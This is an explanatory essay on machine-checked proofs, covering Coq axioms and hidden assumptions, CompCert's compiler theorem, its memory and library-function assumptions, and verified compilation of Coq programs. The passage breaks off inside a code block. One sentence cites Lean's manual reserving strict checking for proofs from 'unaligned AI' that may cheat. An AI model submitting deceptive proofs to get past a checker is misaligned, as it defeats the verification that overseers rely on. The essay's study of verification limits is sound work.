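# What a machine-checked proof establishes when the runtime is assumed, and what follows for formal guarantees about AI systems

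## What it means to prove a program correct on an assumed machine

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which runs the program on some of its inputs, a proof covers every input. These proofs are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them, so researchers have another program check each step. Industry has begun to rely on such proofs. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control platform whose engineers compile its C code with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. There are now proposals for the same kind of guarantee about neural networks, AI agents and the effects of AI systems on the world.

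A correctness theorem is about a set of definitions and assumptions that stand for the processor, its memory and the services the program uses. How much the proof establishes about a real device depends on how accurately those definitions and assumptions describe it.

### The parts of a machine-checked proof

People or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every proof step. CompCert's proof uses a proof assistant named Coq, which its developers renamed Rocq in 2025. A beginner's exercise in Coq is to prove that n + 0 = n for every natural number n.

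Hardly anyone writes out such a proof in full. Users call tactics, which are procedures that search for a proof and assemble it, and a part of Coq called the kernel then checks whether the result proves the stated theorem. If a buggy tactic produces nonsense for n + 0 = n, the kernel rejects it. The Rocq Prover manual says this is why users need not fear bugs in even complicated tactics. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria wrote rules for using Coq when certifying security products. These rules, *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria Evaluations* (2021), warn that a malicious add-on can trick the kernel, and have evaluators run a separate checker as well. Kernels can also be large. Jang, Gaulin and colleagues (2025) put Coq's at about 41,000 lines of code.

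An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof and that later theorems may depend on. For example, Coq's basic logic does not include the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false), so users who want it declare it as an axiom. They can also declare a false statement as an axiom. The manual for Lean, another proof assistant, warns that axioms can be used to prove even false propositions and that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

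A semantics is a mathematical definition of what the programs in a language, or the instructions of a processor, do. One line of it might be "After the ADD instruction, the first register holds the sum of the two registers". A proof's machine model is the semantics it uses in place of the real processor and memory. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009), which describes much of CompCert, assigns each program its observable behaviours, such as terminating, running forever or "going wrong" on an undefined operation. Its definitions begin with the words "we assume given semantics", and the assumption covers both the source and target languages.

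The runtime is the code and services that a compiled program relies on while it runs. In many languages it includes a garbage collector, which reclaims memory that the program has finished with. The programmer did not write the garbage collector and has usually proved nothing about it. This is true even for many programs written in Coq. Users commonly translate them into the language OCaml to run them, and no proof covers the translation, the OCaml compiler or OCaml's runtime, according to a 2019 paper that Yallop (2025) sets as reading in *Verified compilation*.

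All of this belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything the proof does not cover but that must be right for the running system to have the proved property. For a verified program on a laptop, that includes the kernel, any axioms, the machine model, the garbage collector and the chip.

### Doubling a number on an 8-bit adder

Correctness theorems have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions A, then guarantee G holds." To conclude that G holds of a particular device, one also needs A to hold of that device, which the proof does not establish. The evidence for A is empirical and can be strong or weak. It consists of tests on the chip, the manufacturer's documentation and years of use without trouble.

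A program doubles a number by adding it to itself. Its author models the adder as addition on integers of any size and proves that x + x = 2x, and Coq accepts the proof. Someone then runs the program on a processor whose adder handles 8 bits, enough for the numbers from 0 to 255, and gives it the input 200. The true sum is 400, or 110010000 in binary. The adder keeps only the last eight of those nine digits, 10010000, and returns 144.

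The theorem is still true because the program would return 400 on a machine with unbounded integers. The output is wrong because the device's integers are bounded. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the fault, and a few casual tests might also miss it, because the program is correct for every input up to 127.

One repair is to replace A with an assumption the device satisfies, which is that the adder returns the remainder of x + y after division by 256. The author can then prove that the program returns 2x whenever x is at most 127. This bound cannot be higher, because an input of 128 gives 0. The new guarantee is weaker than the old one, but it applies to the device as long as the chip works as its designers intended.

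### Three places where an assumption can sit

The author of the original proof can write down the assumption about the adder in three ways. The first is a declared axiom:

```
Parameter add : Z -> Z -> Z.
Axiom add_exact : forall x y, add x y = x + y.
Definition double x := add x x.
Theorem double_ok : forall x, double x = 2 * x.
```

Here Z is Coq's name for integers of any size, and `add` is a name with no definition. The axiom is the only thing known about `add`. Coq's Print Assumptions command displays the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on, according to Coq's *Commands*. For this theorem it prints `add` and `add_exact`. ANSSI requires evaluators to run the command on key theorems.

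The author can also make the assumption a hypothesis in the theorem statement:

```
Definition double (add : Z -> Z -> Z) x := add x x.
Theorem double_ok : forall add,
  (forall x y, add x y = x + y) ->
  forall x, double add x = 2 * x.
```

This theorem holds for any adder that adds exactly. Print Assumptions now prints "Closed under the global context", Coq's message for a theorem with no dependencies. The message is accurate because the condition is now part of the theorem's statement, but it doesn't mean that the theorem assumes nothing about the hardware. Readers have to check the statement itself for such assumptions. This takes some care in long developments, because developers often declare their hypotheses once, at the top of a section of a file. When the section closes, as the Rocq Prover manual explains, Coq turns them into explicit parameters of everything that depends on them,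 so the final statement can be longer than the one the developer typed. ANSSI therefore requires developers who state their main theorems this way to list the hypotheses that each proof uses.

The last possibility is a choice built into a definition:

```
Definition add (x y : Z) := x + y.
Definition double x := add x x.
Theorem double_ok : forall x, double x = 2 * x.
```

The theorem line matches the one in the axiom version character for character. Print Assumptions reports no dependencies, and the statement contains no condition. The claim about the hardware now lies entirely in the first line's use of the type Z and the plus sign.

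This kind of assumption is the hardest to see, because Coq does not treat it as an assumption. The definition names a function on the integers, and such a definition cannot be false. It is false only as a description of a chip, which Coq cannot check. A related command, Print All Dependencies, would list `add`, but among all the other constants the theorem depends on, without marking it as the one that represents hardware. A reader therefore has to check the definitions against the processor's manual. Real cases are much like the toy one. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) notes that CompCert models memory as infinite, so a request for more memory always succeeds in the model.

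Declared assumptions can be partly checked. ANSSI asks developers to exhibit some model, however trivial, that satisfies their hypotheses. Its example is an access-control system with an operation that merges two permissions. The model uses natural numbers as permissions, merges two by taking the larger, and lets a permission authorise every action whose number is no higher than its own. The model need not resemble a real product, because it only has to show that the hypotheses do not contradict one another. Contradictory hypotheses can be used to prove anything. Suppose the doubling proof assumed `add_exact` and also assumed, correctly, that the adder never returns more than 255. Then `add 200 200` would equal 400 and also be at most 255, and Coq would accept a proof, based on that contradiction, that the program always returns 7.

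Consistency is much weaker than truth, though. On its own, `add_exact` passes ANSSI's test because ordinary addition is a model of it, but the 8-bit adder violates `add_exact`.

Definitions can also make a theorem empty. ANSSI gives the example of a type of binary trees in which the only way to build a tree requires two smaller trees. No first tree can exist, so any theorem that begins "for every tree" is true but uninformative. The agency requires developers to prove that each type they define has at least one member, or to justify in depth why they have not.

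### How likely the guarantee is to fail

If A holds of the device and the theorem really follows from the definitions and axioms, then G holds. G can therefore fail only if A is false or if the checker accepted a bad proof. Since the probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities,

P(G fails) ≤ P(A is false) + P(the checker accepted a bad proof).

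The inequality holds whether or not the two events are independent. It is a case of a theorem that Patrick Suppes proved in 1966. *Logic and Probability* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the general form, which is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the device breaks an assumption and a 1 in a million chance that the checker accepted a bad proof. The bound is then 0.010001. Making the checker a thousand times more reliable would lower the bound by about one part in ten thousand, while halving the chance that the device breaks an assumption would nearly halve it. The chance of accepting a bad proof is plausibly small in ordinary work. Bugs in Coq's checking do turn up, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely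 that compiler developers would accidentally exploit one without noticing. That reasoning assumes the proof's author is acting in good faith. Lean's manual reserves its strictest checking procedure for cases where the author may have a motive to cheat, such as proof competitions with large rewards and "unaligned AI".

In practice A is a long list of assumptions, and each one adds its own probability of being false to the bound on the probability of failure. Thirty assumptions, each with one chance in a thousand of being false, allow a failure probability of up to 3 per cent. The actual probability may be lower. If A is known to be false, as with the 8-bit adder, the bound is 1, which is uninformative, yet a user who never doubles a number above 127 will never see a wrong answer. The proof does not supply the probability of A, which has to be judged from tests and documentation.

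### A wrong model and a wrong specification

So far the guarantee has been the one the user wanted, but the environment the proof describes has differed from the one in which the system runs. This difference is a model gap. A proved program can also fail the user when there is no model gap. Suppose the user wants a program that doubles its input, and the author writes the specification "the result is even". A program that always returns 0 meets this specification on both the 8-bit processor and the ideal one. The assumptions are true, the proof is valid and G holds, but the program is useless. In a milder example from Leroy, the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. Both programs meet the specification, so if the user needs 7, the specification has to require it.

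No proof checker can catch this. According to the Lean manual, even Lean's strictest check is meaningful only if the theorem statement is correct. The bound doesn't cover it either, because it limits the probability that G fails, and here G holds. Limiting the probability that the user doesn't get what they needed requires a third term, for the chance that G was the wrong thing to ask for.

Engineers can look for a model gap by running the device and comparing its results with the model. Measuring the device won't expose a wrong specification, which only someone who knows what the program is for can recognise. The symptom alone may not show which fault is present. Suppose the author of the doubling proof models the adder faithfully, including the remainder, and then uses the same 8-bit arithmetic to write the specification "the program returns 2x". The theorem now holds for every input and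 the model matches the chip, but the user who enters 200 still gets 144, because 2 times 200 is 144 in 8-bit arithmetic.

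## What the theorem of a verified C compiler says, and what it takes for granted

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. According to CompCert's manual, the makers of a test suite reported in 1995 that 12 of the 20 commercial compilers they evaluated had defects in integer division. Compiler errors are a particular problem for people who prove things about programs, because most verification tools examine the C source code, while the processor runs the compiler's output. CompCert's theorem relates a C program to the assembly program that CompCert produces from it, so that a proof about the C program can count as a proof about the assembly program.

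### What the outside world can observe

The theorem compares the two programs only by their observable events. CompCert's Coq file Events.v defines four kinds of event: a system call, a read of a volatile variable, a write to one, and an annotation the programmer placed in the code. C programmers use volatile variables for hardware registers and other memory that can be changed from outside the program. A system call event records the call's name, its arguments and its result.

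A trace is a sequence of events, and a behaviour is a trace together with the outcome of the run. CompCert's *Whole-program behaviors* defines four outcomes. The program can terminate with an exit code, compute forever without producing another event, produce events forever, or "go wrong", which means reaching a state from which the semantics allows no next step.

For example, a program might read a number n, print entry n of a ten-entry array, and exit. If the user types 3 and that entry is 42, the trace is "read 3, print 42" and the outcome is termination. If the user types 12, the trace is "read 12" and the program goes wrong, because the array has no entry 12.

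Execution time and memory use are not part of a behaviour. The theorem would therefore hold for a compiler that made every program a thousand times slower. It would also hold for one that changed a constant-time password check to stop at the first wrong character, which helps an attacker guess the password.

### The theorem and its two conditions

Write Beh(p) for the set of behaviours that the semantics assigns to a program p, with every possible sequence of inputs included. In this notation, a theorem in CompCert's *Module Complements* reads as follows. If CompCert compiles the C program p into the assembly program a without reporting an error, and no behaviour in Beh(p) goes wrong, then

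Beh(a) ⊆ Beh(p).

The inclusion means that anything the assembly program can do, the C program could also have done. It goes only one way because C leaves some choices to the compiler. If the functions f and g each print their own name, a C program that computes `f() + g()` may print "fg" or "gf", and the compiled program needs to do only one of these. If Beh(a) were empty, the inclusion would still hold, but the theorem would be worthless. CompCert's developers ruled this out by separately proving that every program has at least one behaviour. That proof uses the law of excluded middle, which Coq users have to declare as an axiom.

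CompCert may reject a program, so the theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, although nobody could use it. The theorem doesn't cover how often CompCert accepts useful programs, so that has to be tested.

The condition about going wrong concerns undefined behaviour. The C standard gives no meaning to some operations, such as reading past the end of an array, and lets compilers do anything with a program that performs one. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, explains that CompCert's semantics gives some of these operations a definite meaning, while others, such as using a null pointer, make the program go wrong. Signed addition that overflows, for example, has a specified result, so CompCert's integers are bounded like the processor's and the mistake in the doubling proof does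 not arise here. The condition therefore refers to CompCert's definition of C, which defines somewhat more behaviour than the standard does.

Read strictly, the condition excludes the array program, because the program goes wrong for some input. The theorem above therefore gives no guarantee, even for the user who types 3. CompCert's developers derived this theorem from a finer one that does cover this user. Under the finer theorem, for every behaviour of the assembly program there is a behaviour of the C program that is either identical to it or goes wrong after producing some initial part of the same trace. When the user types 3, the C program cannot go wrong, so the compiled program must print 42. When the user types 12, the compiled program must still read the 12, but after that it may do anything.

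Users usually want the assembly program to satisfy the same specification as the C program. CompCert's developers define a specification as a set of acceptable behaviours. If the set contains no behaviour that goes wrong, and every behaviour of the C program is in it, then every behaviour of the assembly program is in it too. The set must exclude behaviours that go wrong because a C program that always goes wrong satisfies the specification "the program goes wrong", but the compiled version may well run without trouble.

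### Proving it by matching steps

A direct proof would show that each step of the assembly program corresponds to steps of the C program. CompCert's *Module Smallstep* defines this as a backward simulation. For most of the compiler, the developers proved a forward simulation, which is easier and starts from the steps of the source program.

To build a forward simulation, the developers first define when a state of the source program matches a state of the target program, for instance when every variable has the same value in both. They then prove three things:

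- The two programs start in matching states.
- If the states match and the source takes a step, the target can take some steps that produce the same events and lead to a state that matches again.
- If the states match and the source has finished, the target has finished with the same exit code.

By applying the middle fact repeatedly, we can match any run of the source with a run of the target that has the same trace.

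"Some steps" may mean none, since a compiler often deletes instructions that do nothing. But if the target could always match a source step with no steps, a target that has stopped would count as matching a source that loops forever. The developers therefore attach a quantity to each state, such as a natural number, that must decrease whenever the source takes a step and the target does not. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so if the source runs forever, the target must too.

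A forward simulation shows that the target can do what the source does, but the theorem requires the converse, that the target does only what the source allows. The converse follows because assembly code is deterministic. If the source has behaviour B and does not go wrong, the forward simulation shows that the target also has behaviour B. Since the target is deterministic, B is its only behaviour.

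Programs that read input are not deterministic in this simple sense, because the user might type 3 or 12. CompCert's proof instead requires that the target's next state depend only on its current state and the input it receives, and that the source be able to continue whatever input arrives. The argument then works for each sequence of inputs separately.

### One assignment through two passes

CompCert translates a program in many small stages, called passes, each of which rewrites it into a slightly lower-level language or improves it. Consider the C assignment `y = x * 8 + 5`, where x and y are 32-bit integers and the target is a processor such as RISC-V. Two of the passes change it roughly like this:

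```
before:                       y = x * 8 + 5
after instruction selection:  y = add_constant 5 (shift_left 3 x)
after RTL generation:         r3 = shift_left 3 r1
                              r2 = add_constant 5 r3
```

Instruction selection picks operations that the processor performs quickly. Here it replaces a multiplication by 8 with a left shift of three binary places. Both versions carry out the assignment in one step, so the simulation matches one step with one step. The remaining proof must show that x times 8 and x shifted left by three places are the same 32-bit number for every x, including values for which the true product does not fit into 32 bits and both operations lose the same leading bits.

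RTL (register transfer language) generation breaks expressions into single instructions that work on registers. Suppose a source state and a target state match when register r1 contains the value of x and r2 the value of y. If x is 10, the source sets y to 85 in one step. The target takes two steps, first putting 80 into r3 and then 85 into r2, and the states match again.

Between those two steps, r3 holds 80 and r2 still holds the old value of y. No source state corresponds to this one, because the source program changes y from its old value to 85 in a single step. A forward simulation can skip such intermediate states, which a backward simulation would have to relate to the source.

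The compiler has to handle every expression, not only the one in this assignment, so the developers use induction on the structure of the expression. They assume that the code for the inner expression leaves its value in r3 without changing any variable's register, and show that the final addition then puts the right value into r2. Teaching slides from IRISA, a French research institute, apply the same induction to a machine that keeps intermediate results on a stack. The code for one operand pushes a number onto the stack, the code for the other pushes a second, and an addition instruction replaces both with their sum.

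Forward simulations can be chained. If a source state matches an intermediate state, which matches a target state, then the source state matches the target state. CompCert has 15 passes and 8 intermediate languages according to its manual, but the finer list in its *Module Compiler* has 21 entries, six of which depend on compiler options. The developers join all 21 simulations into one and convert it to a backward simulation once, at the end. They handle the choice of evaluation order for expressions like `f() + g()` separately, with a backward simulation from the start, because there the source allows behaviors that the target does not.

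Each intermediate language needs its own semantics, but because the simulation proofs are chained together, the final theorem refers only to the semantics of C and of assembly code. A reader can therefore understand what the theorem means without studying the middle of the compiler. Even if the developers had defined an intermediate language strangely, the theorem would be no weaker as long as they had still proved the simulations on either side of it.

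### What CompCert assumes about library functions

A C program calls functions that CompCert did not compile, such as those in the C library. For most of these, Events.v contains a declared parameter and an axiom. This is the first of the three forms in which the doubling proof could state its assumption. The parameter represents the effect of any named function as a relation between what a call starts with (the arguments and the memory) and what it produces (the event, the result and the resulting memory). The axiom gives this relation ten properties. A second parameter and axiom cover inline assembly, which is processor code written inside a C program.

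The table puts the ten properties in words. The violations on the right are illustrations of what a real function might do.

| Assumed property of an external function | How a real function could violate it |
|---|---|
| Its result has the type that its declaration promises | A header file declares the result as an integer, but the function returns a floating-point number |
| Its effect does not change if the program changes but its global names stay the same | It computes a checksum of the calling program's machine code |
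| Blocks of memory that existed before the call still exist afterwards, even if freed | It restores a snapshot of memory from before a block's creation |
| It does not extend the program's access to an existing block | It makes a read-only table writable |
| It does not change memory that is not writable | It writes into a constant string |
| It works the same, or gives a more definite result, if blocks are larger or hold more definite values | It reads past the end of a buffer and acts on what it finds there |
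| It works the same if the compiler has moved or merged blocks, and leaves alone any memory that the compiler added | It copies a long line into a short buffer and overwrites a return address |
| It produces at most one event | It sorts a list by calling back a comparison function that prints each comparison |
| If it can return after one answer from the outside world, it can return after any other of the same type | It ends the program when a sensor reading is out of range |
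| The same arguments, memory and event always lead to the same result and memory | It returns a random number from a hidden state, without an event |

The axiom cannot introduce a contradiction, because each of the ten properties has the form "if a call returns, then ...", and a function that never returns satisfies them all. ANSSI asks developers to provide this kind of trivial model, but as with the doubling proof, it is no evidence about the real library.

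Some of the violations are bugs that a programmer would want to fix anyway, but others occur in ordinary code, such as a function that reads a 100-byte message from a network into a buffer. The last property in the table requires two calls that start from the same state and fetch different messages to produce different events. It allows these events to differ only in the result they record, which is a single value of at most 64 bits. There are far more 100-byte messages than 64-bit values, so some different messages must produce the same event, which violates the property. It is hard to see how this could lead CompCert to miscompile a program, since the proof needs the property mainly to establish that assembly code is deterministic. Strictly, though, the theorem does not apply to a program that calls such a function. A function that reads one character at a time does not have this problem.

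The ten properties do not mention registers. By convention, a function must restore certain registers before it returns, and compiled code relies on this. CompCert's developers built that assumption into the definition of the assembly language, where a call to an external function leaves those registers unchanged. Handwritten assembly can break the convention. *CompCertM* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2020) extends CompCert to programs that combine C with handwritten assembly. It classifies a violation of the convention as undefined behaviour, so users have to show that their assembly respects it. The extension made the correctness proofs of the compiler passes about 19 per cent longer.

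Song and colleagues also removed one assumption altogether. On some processors, CompCert converts large unsigned integers to floating-point numbers by calling a short assembly routine named utod. CompCert's developers had taken the routine's correctness as an axiom. Song and colleagues added its instructions to the model and proved that they compute the result the axiom specified. The same could in principle be done for other library functions, one at a time.

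In an older version of the file, CompCert's *Library Events*, every external call was an event, and programs could pass only integers and floating-point numbers to the outside world. Without pointers, an external function could not access the program's memory, so most of the ten properties would have had nothing to apply to. But that theorem did not cover programs that pass strings to library functions. To extend it to such programs, the developers had to assume more about the functions.

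### Memory that never runs out

Events.v uses a definition instead of an axiom for `malloc`, the function with which C programs request memory, and under that definition a request always succeeds. A real `malloc` returns a null pointer when no memory is left, which careful programmers check for. In CompCert's model the check never finds a null pointer, so an optimisation could delete it without violating the theorem.

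The definition follows from the way CompCert models memory. Memory is a collection of separate blocks, and an address is a pair of a block and a position within it, as CertiKOS's *Library compcert.common.Memtype* describes. (CertiKOS is a verified operating system kernel whose developers use a version of CompCert.) Adding to a pointer changes the position but never the block, so a program that counts too far in one array goes wrong instead of reaching another. The supply of new blocks is unlimited. All the compiler's languages, from C down to assembly, use this model.

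A real program keeps the local data of its active function calls in a region of fixed size called the stack. In CompCert's model there is no such region. Each call receives a fresh block of its own, which disappears when the function returns, and since allocation always succeeds, calls can nest to any depth. Here is a function that calls itself n times and returns n:

```
int depth(int n) { return n == 0 ? 0 : 1 + depth(n - 1); }
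```

According to the theorem, a compiled program that prints `depth(10000000)` prints 10000000. On a 64-bit laptop, each pending call needs at least 8 bytes of stack for its return address, so ten million calls need at least 80 megabytes. With the 8 megabytes of stack that Linux commonly gives a program, the program crashes. The theorem is still true, because it is about an assembly program running on a machine with unlimited memory. The stack cannot overflow on that machine, so the theorem does not rule out an overflow on the laptop.

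### Theorems for a finite stack

The theorem can become false if the C program and its compiled version are given the same finite memory. Compiled code may need more stack than the C program appears to, because the compiler uses the stack to store return addresses and values that do not fit into registers. A program that fits into memory as C could therefore overflow after compilation. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this problem.

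Quantitative CompCert, a version developed at Yale, records function calls and returns in the trace and reports how much stack each function needs. Together these determine the peak stack use of any run. If the peak does not exceed the size of the stack, the extended theorem guarantees that the assembly program behaves as the C program does and does not overflow the stack. Users can prove that the peak stays within the stack's size by reasoning about the C source.

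Another group of researchers dropped the assumption of infinite memory from the semantics, so allocation can fail in the C program too. They then had to prove that the compiled program uses no more memory than the source.

In Stack-Aware CompCert, each function's stack requirement is part of the semantics. In CertiKOS's *Module CminorX*, for example, the definition of how a program runs takes an extra parameter, a table that assigns an integer to every function name. The semantics can then count the stack space that each call in the source program will need after compilation, and a program that exceeds the limit goes wrong at the source level. In the final assembly code, the local data of all calls lie side by side in one finite stack, as on a real machine.

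Quantitative CompCert and Stack-Aware CompCert both take an assumption that was built into a definition and make it a condition that users can try to prove. How hard this is depends on the program. For `depth`, no bound holds for every n. But MISRA C, a set of rules for critical software, excludes recursive functions and dynamic memory allocation. In a program that follows these rules, an engineer can add up the stack requirements along the deepest chain of calls and compare the total with the size of the stack. The assumption of infinite memory is therefore least troublesome in the kind of software CompCert was designed for.

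### Where the proof stops

The proof ends at an assembly program that is "ready for pretty-printing and assembling", in the words of CompCert's source code. This program is still a data structure inside Coq. The last instruction of the example is a record containing an operation's name, two registers and the number 5. CompCert prints the records as text, an assembler turns the text into binary code, and a linker combines the result with libraries to produce something a processor can run. The assembler and linker are ordinary programs from other suppliers. If the printing code wrote r4 where the record has r3, the theorem would still be true, but every compiled program might be wrong.

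The proof also begins only after CompCert has read the C program, checked it for type errors and slightly simplified it. Of these early steps, only the parser has a proof. By the manual's estimate, proofs cover about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations. Auditors have found errors in the unproved parts. A commercial tool, Valex, compares the finished executable with the assembly code, and researchers have built and verified an assembler that extends the proof to standard object files.

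For years, the theorem covered only programs that CompCert compiled as a whole, although in practice people compile files separately and link them. Researchers at Seoul National University set out to prove the theorem for separate compilation and found that it was false for CompCert 2.4. In their two-file example, the first file sets a variable x to 1, then sets it to 0 through a pointer defined in the second file, and prints x + x. The program should print 0, but the compiled version printed 2, because the compiler's analysis of read-only memory was incorrect when files were compiled separately. The optimisation that caused the error had been proved correct, but only for whole-program compilation.

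Leroy corrected the error, and the current theorem covers separate compilation, provided that CompCert compiles every file. Linking with a library compiled by GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, works in practice, but according to CompCert's website, the formal guarantee does not extend to the linked program.

### What a reader can learn from the statement alone

The limitation to whole programs was visible in the theorem, as are the two conditions, the one-way inclusion, and the fact that the conclusion is about an assembly program rather than an executable file. A reader who knows some Coq can find all of this in a few lines.

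Other assumptions, such as the infinite memory, are in the definitions of the two semantics, which the theorem's statement mentions only by name. Print Assumptions does not list them, as in the last version of the doubling proof. It does list the axioms about external functions, but alongside entries that hardly matter, such as a parameter for a function that prints the program halfway through compilation. In Coq's logic, that function does not affect the compiler's output.

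The theorem's statement and definitions don't establish whether its assumptions hold for a particular program on a particular machine, and some assumptions are easier to check than others. The compiler reports whether compilation succeeded. Tools that analyse C code can often prove that a program has no undefined behaviour, and an engineer can often calculate a bound on its stack use. CompCert includes no check of the ten properties of library functions or of the match between the assembly semantics and the chip.

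## Compiling Coq programs: garbage collectors, machine integers and foreign code

CompCert is a Coq program. Its theorem is about functions written in Gallina, Coq's programming language, and Coq can check the theorem without running them. But compiling a C file requires an executable version of those functions, which other tools have to produce. The same is true of every program written and proved correct in Coq. Using these tools, and the runtime they attach to the program, requires further assumptions.

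### Extraction to OCaml

A Gallina function can carry proofs along with its data. For example, a function that computes aᵏ can take a proof that a is not zero as an argument and return a proof that the result is not zero. Dima (2025), in *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq’s extraction pipeline*, explains that the type system forbids any computed value from depending on a proof, so a tool can safely replace all the proofs with dummy values. Extraction does this and prints the rest as OCaml source code, with casts where the two languages' type systems differ. The ordinary OCaml compiler then produces the executable.

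None of these tools comes with a proof, and *Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) reports that the extractor has known bugs, some of which produce incorrect code. CompCert also runs as extracted code, so an extraction bug could in principle make it miscompile a C program despite its proof. But the bug would have to damage CompCert in a way that made it translate the program wrongly without failing. Mullen and colleagues make this argument about their own compiler, Œuf, which also runs as extracted OCaml code. The argument doesn't cover programs that people extract directly, because an extraction bug can make those programs wrong without first damaging a compiler.

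### Four verified routes

Researchers have built verified replacements for parts of this chain. Œuf compiles a small subset of Gallina to Cminor, one of CompCert's intermediate languages, which CompCert then compiles to assembly. CertiCoq compiles all of Gallina to Clight, a simplified form of C that CompCert also uses. *CertiCoq-Wasm* (Meier, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) replaces CertiCoq's last stage with one that produces WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers can run. Verified extraction, by Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau, keeps the OCaml compiler but passes code to it at a later stage, in a language called Malfunction.

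| Route | Source | Target semantics | Theorem | Assumed of the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Œuf | A subset of Gallina | Cminor, then CompCert's assembly | A call with matching data always returns the matching result | Memory never runs out, and the calling C code follows Œuf's conventions |
| CertiCoq | All of Gallina | Clight | For the code generator only: if the program's value is v, the C code finishes with v in memory | The garbage collector meets its interface, and a test can tell pointers from integers |
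| CertiCoq-Wasm | CertiCoq's intermediate language | WebAssembly, as defined in a Coq library called WasmCert-Coq | The program produces the matching value or reports that memory ran out | The WebAssembly engine follows that definition |
| Verified extraction | Gallina | Malfunction | An extracted function gives the right results if its arguments behave like Coq functions | OCaml's later compiler stages, garbage collector and other services are correct |

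A compiler written in Coq can't inspect a Gallina function directly, so a plug-in has to build a syntax tree of the function for it. If the plug-in builds the wrong tree, every later theorem is about the wrong program. Œuf's developers guard against this by turning the tree back into a Gallina function and having Coq check that it equals the original. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the proof of equality is one word long. This check limits Œuf to a small subset of Gallina that has no user-defined types and allows recursion only through fixed schemes. Mullen and colleagues needed almost 3,000 further lines of code and proof to fit a 200-line definition of the hash function SHA-256 into this subset. CertiCoq accepts all of Gallina, but its developers trust the plug-in.

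Œuf's proof also relies on three facts that its developers had not proved: that compiled code never changes memory allocated earlier, that every program terminates under their formal semantics, and that a forward simulation can be turned into a backward one in their setting. All three are mathematical statements that someone could prove in Coq. The assumption that memory never runs out, however, is false on every real machine. It fails early for Œuf because its compiled programs never free memory. Hashing 55 bytes took 2.2 seconds, and hashing 500 bytes exhausted the 4 gigabytes of address space. With the Boehm garbage collector, an unverified collector for C programs, hashing 500 bytes took 24 seconds, but using it added the collector to the trusted computing base.

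Meier and colleagues' theorem allows for running out of memory. They prove that a compiled program either produces the right value or sets a variable called `out_of_mem` to 1, a guarantee that a finite machine can meet. A compiler whose output always set the variable would also satisfy the theorem, so benchmarks are needed to show that theirs is useful. Their compiled programs never free memory, but each of the eight test programs used less than 45 of the 1,920 megabytes available. One of the eight checks a certificate that a 100-digit number is prime, and they expect it to run out of memory for a 150-digit prime.

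The theorem does not cover a third outcome, an overflow of the engine's call stack. Meier and colleagues say this can happen to larger programs in a mode meant for older engines. The proof also ends before the program is converted to its binary format. It does not cover, for example, the two compilers that Chrome's engine then uses to translate WebAssembly into processor instructions.

Verified extraction leaves the most to be assumed. Its developers proved that types and proofs are removed correctly, but left optimisation and memory management to OCaml. Their theorem also has a condition on the surrounding code. A Coq function may call its argument f twice and rely on getting the same answer both times. OCaml's type checker lets a programmer pass in a function that returns true on the first call and false on the second. No Coq function behaves that way, so the theorem does not apply.

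### A garbage collector with its own proof

CertiCoq's programs free memory with a garbage collector written in C. The collector copies the data the program can still reach into a new region and reuses the old one, so any pointer the program holds may be out of date after a collection. For example, a list of the numbers 6, 8 and 10 that starts at address 8224 may start somewhere else after a collection, and the compiled program then has to use the new address.

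In *Certified code generation from CPS to C*, Savary Bélanger, Weaver and Appel (2019) arranged the generated code so that its calls to the garbage collector are easy to reason about. CertiCoq first rewrites the program so that each function ends by calling the next instead of returning to its caller. The only live pointers when a function starts are therefore its arguments. The function checks whether there is enough free space for the most it could allocate. If there isn't, it stores its arguments in an array, calls the collector and reads them back.

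The proof of the code generator needs three facts about that call:

- The array represents the same values afterwards as before, although the addresses may differ.
- There is now enough free space.
- Nothing outside the collector's own data and the collected region has changed.

Savary Bélanger and colleagues took these facts as assumptions. This let them prove the code generator correct for any collector with the same interface.

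Separately, Wang and colleagues proved that CertiCoq's actual collector is correct. Using the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a system for proving C programs correct in Coq, they showed that the data reachable before and after a collection has the same shape and contents. The work also exposed an overflow. The collector subtracted two pointers to find the size of a memory region, and a difference of 2³¹ or more did not fit in its variable, so the developers limited the size of the largest region.

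Joining the two proofs requires deriving the three assumptions from Wang's theorem. In 2019 Savary Bélanger and colleagues showed that the two descriptions of a collection were compatible, but they did not derive the third fact. The obstacle was that the proofs were in different forms. Wang's theorem is stated in VST's logic, with conditions before and after the call, while the code generator's proof follows the individual steps of Clight. VST's logic is defined in terms of those steps, so unfolding the definitions can close the gap, which is laborious but needs no new idea.

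Korkut, Stark and Appel (2025), in *A Verified Foreign Function Interface between Coq and C*, propose making this connection by giving the compiled program a VST specification like the collector's. The theorem for all of CertiCoq was still unfinished in January 2025. CertiCoq's project page describes large parts of the compiler as verified and others as in progress.

Savary Bélanger and colleagues also assumed, as an axiom, that a function called `isptr` correctly tells pointers from integers. CertiCoq stores a small integer n as 2n + 1, so 6 becomes 13. Pointers are always even, so the machine can tell the two apart by checking the last bit. But in CompCert's memory model an address is a block and a position, with no last bit to check. The axiom is easy to believe, but proving it would require extending CompCert's proof.

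### Integers that Coq describes by axioms

Coq's standard natural numbers are slow. The number 3 is the third successor of zero, and a compiled program stores it as a chain of three records. Coq therefore also offers 63-bit machine integers, one bit short of a machine word because of the tag. Coq's library gives their addition no definition in Gallina. It declares addition as a primitive operation and describes it with an axiom, which in slightly simplified form reads:

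```
Primitive add := #int63_add.
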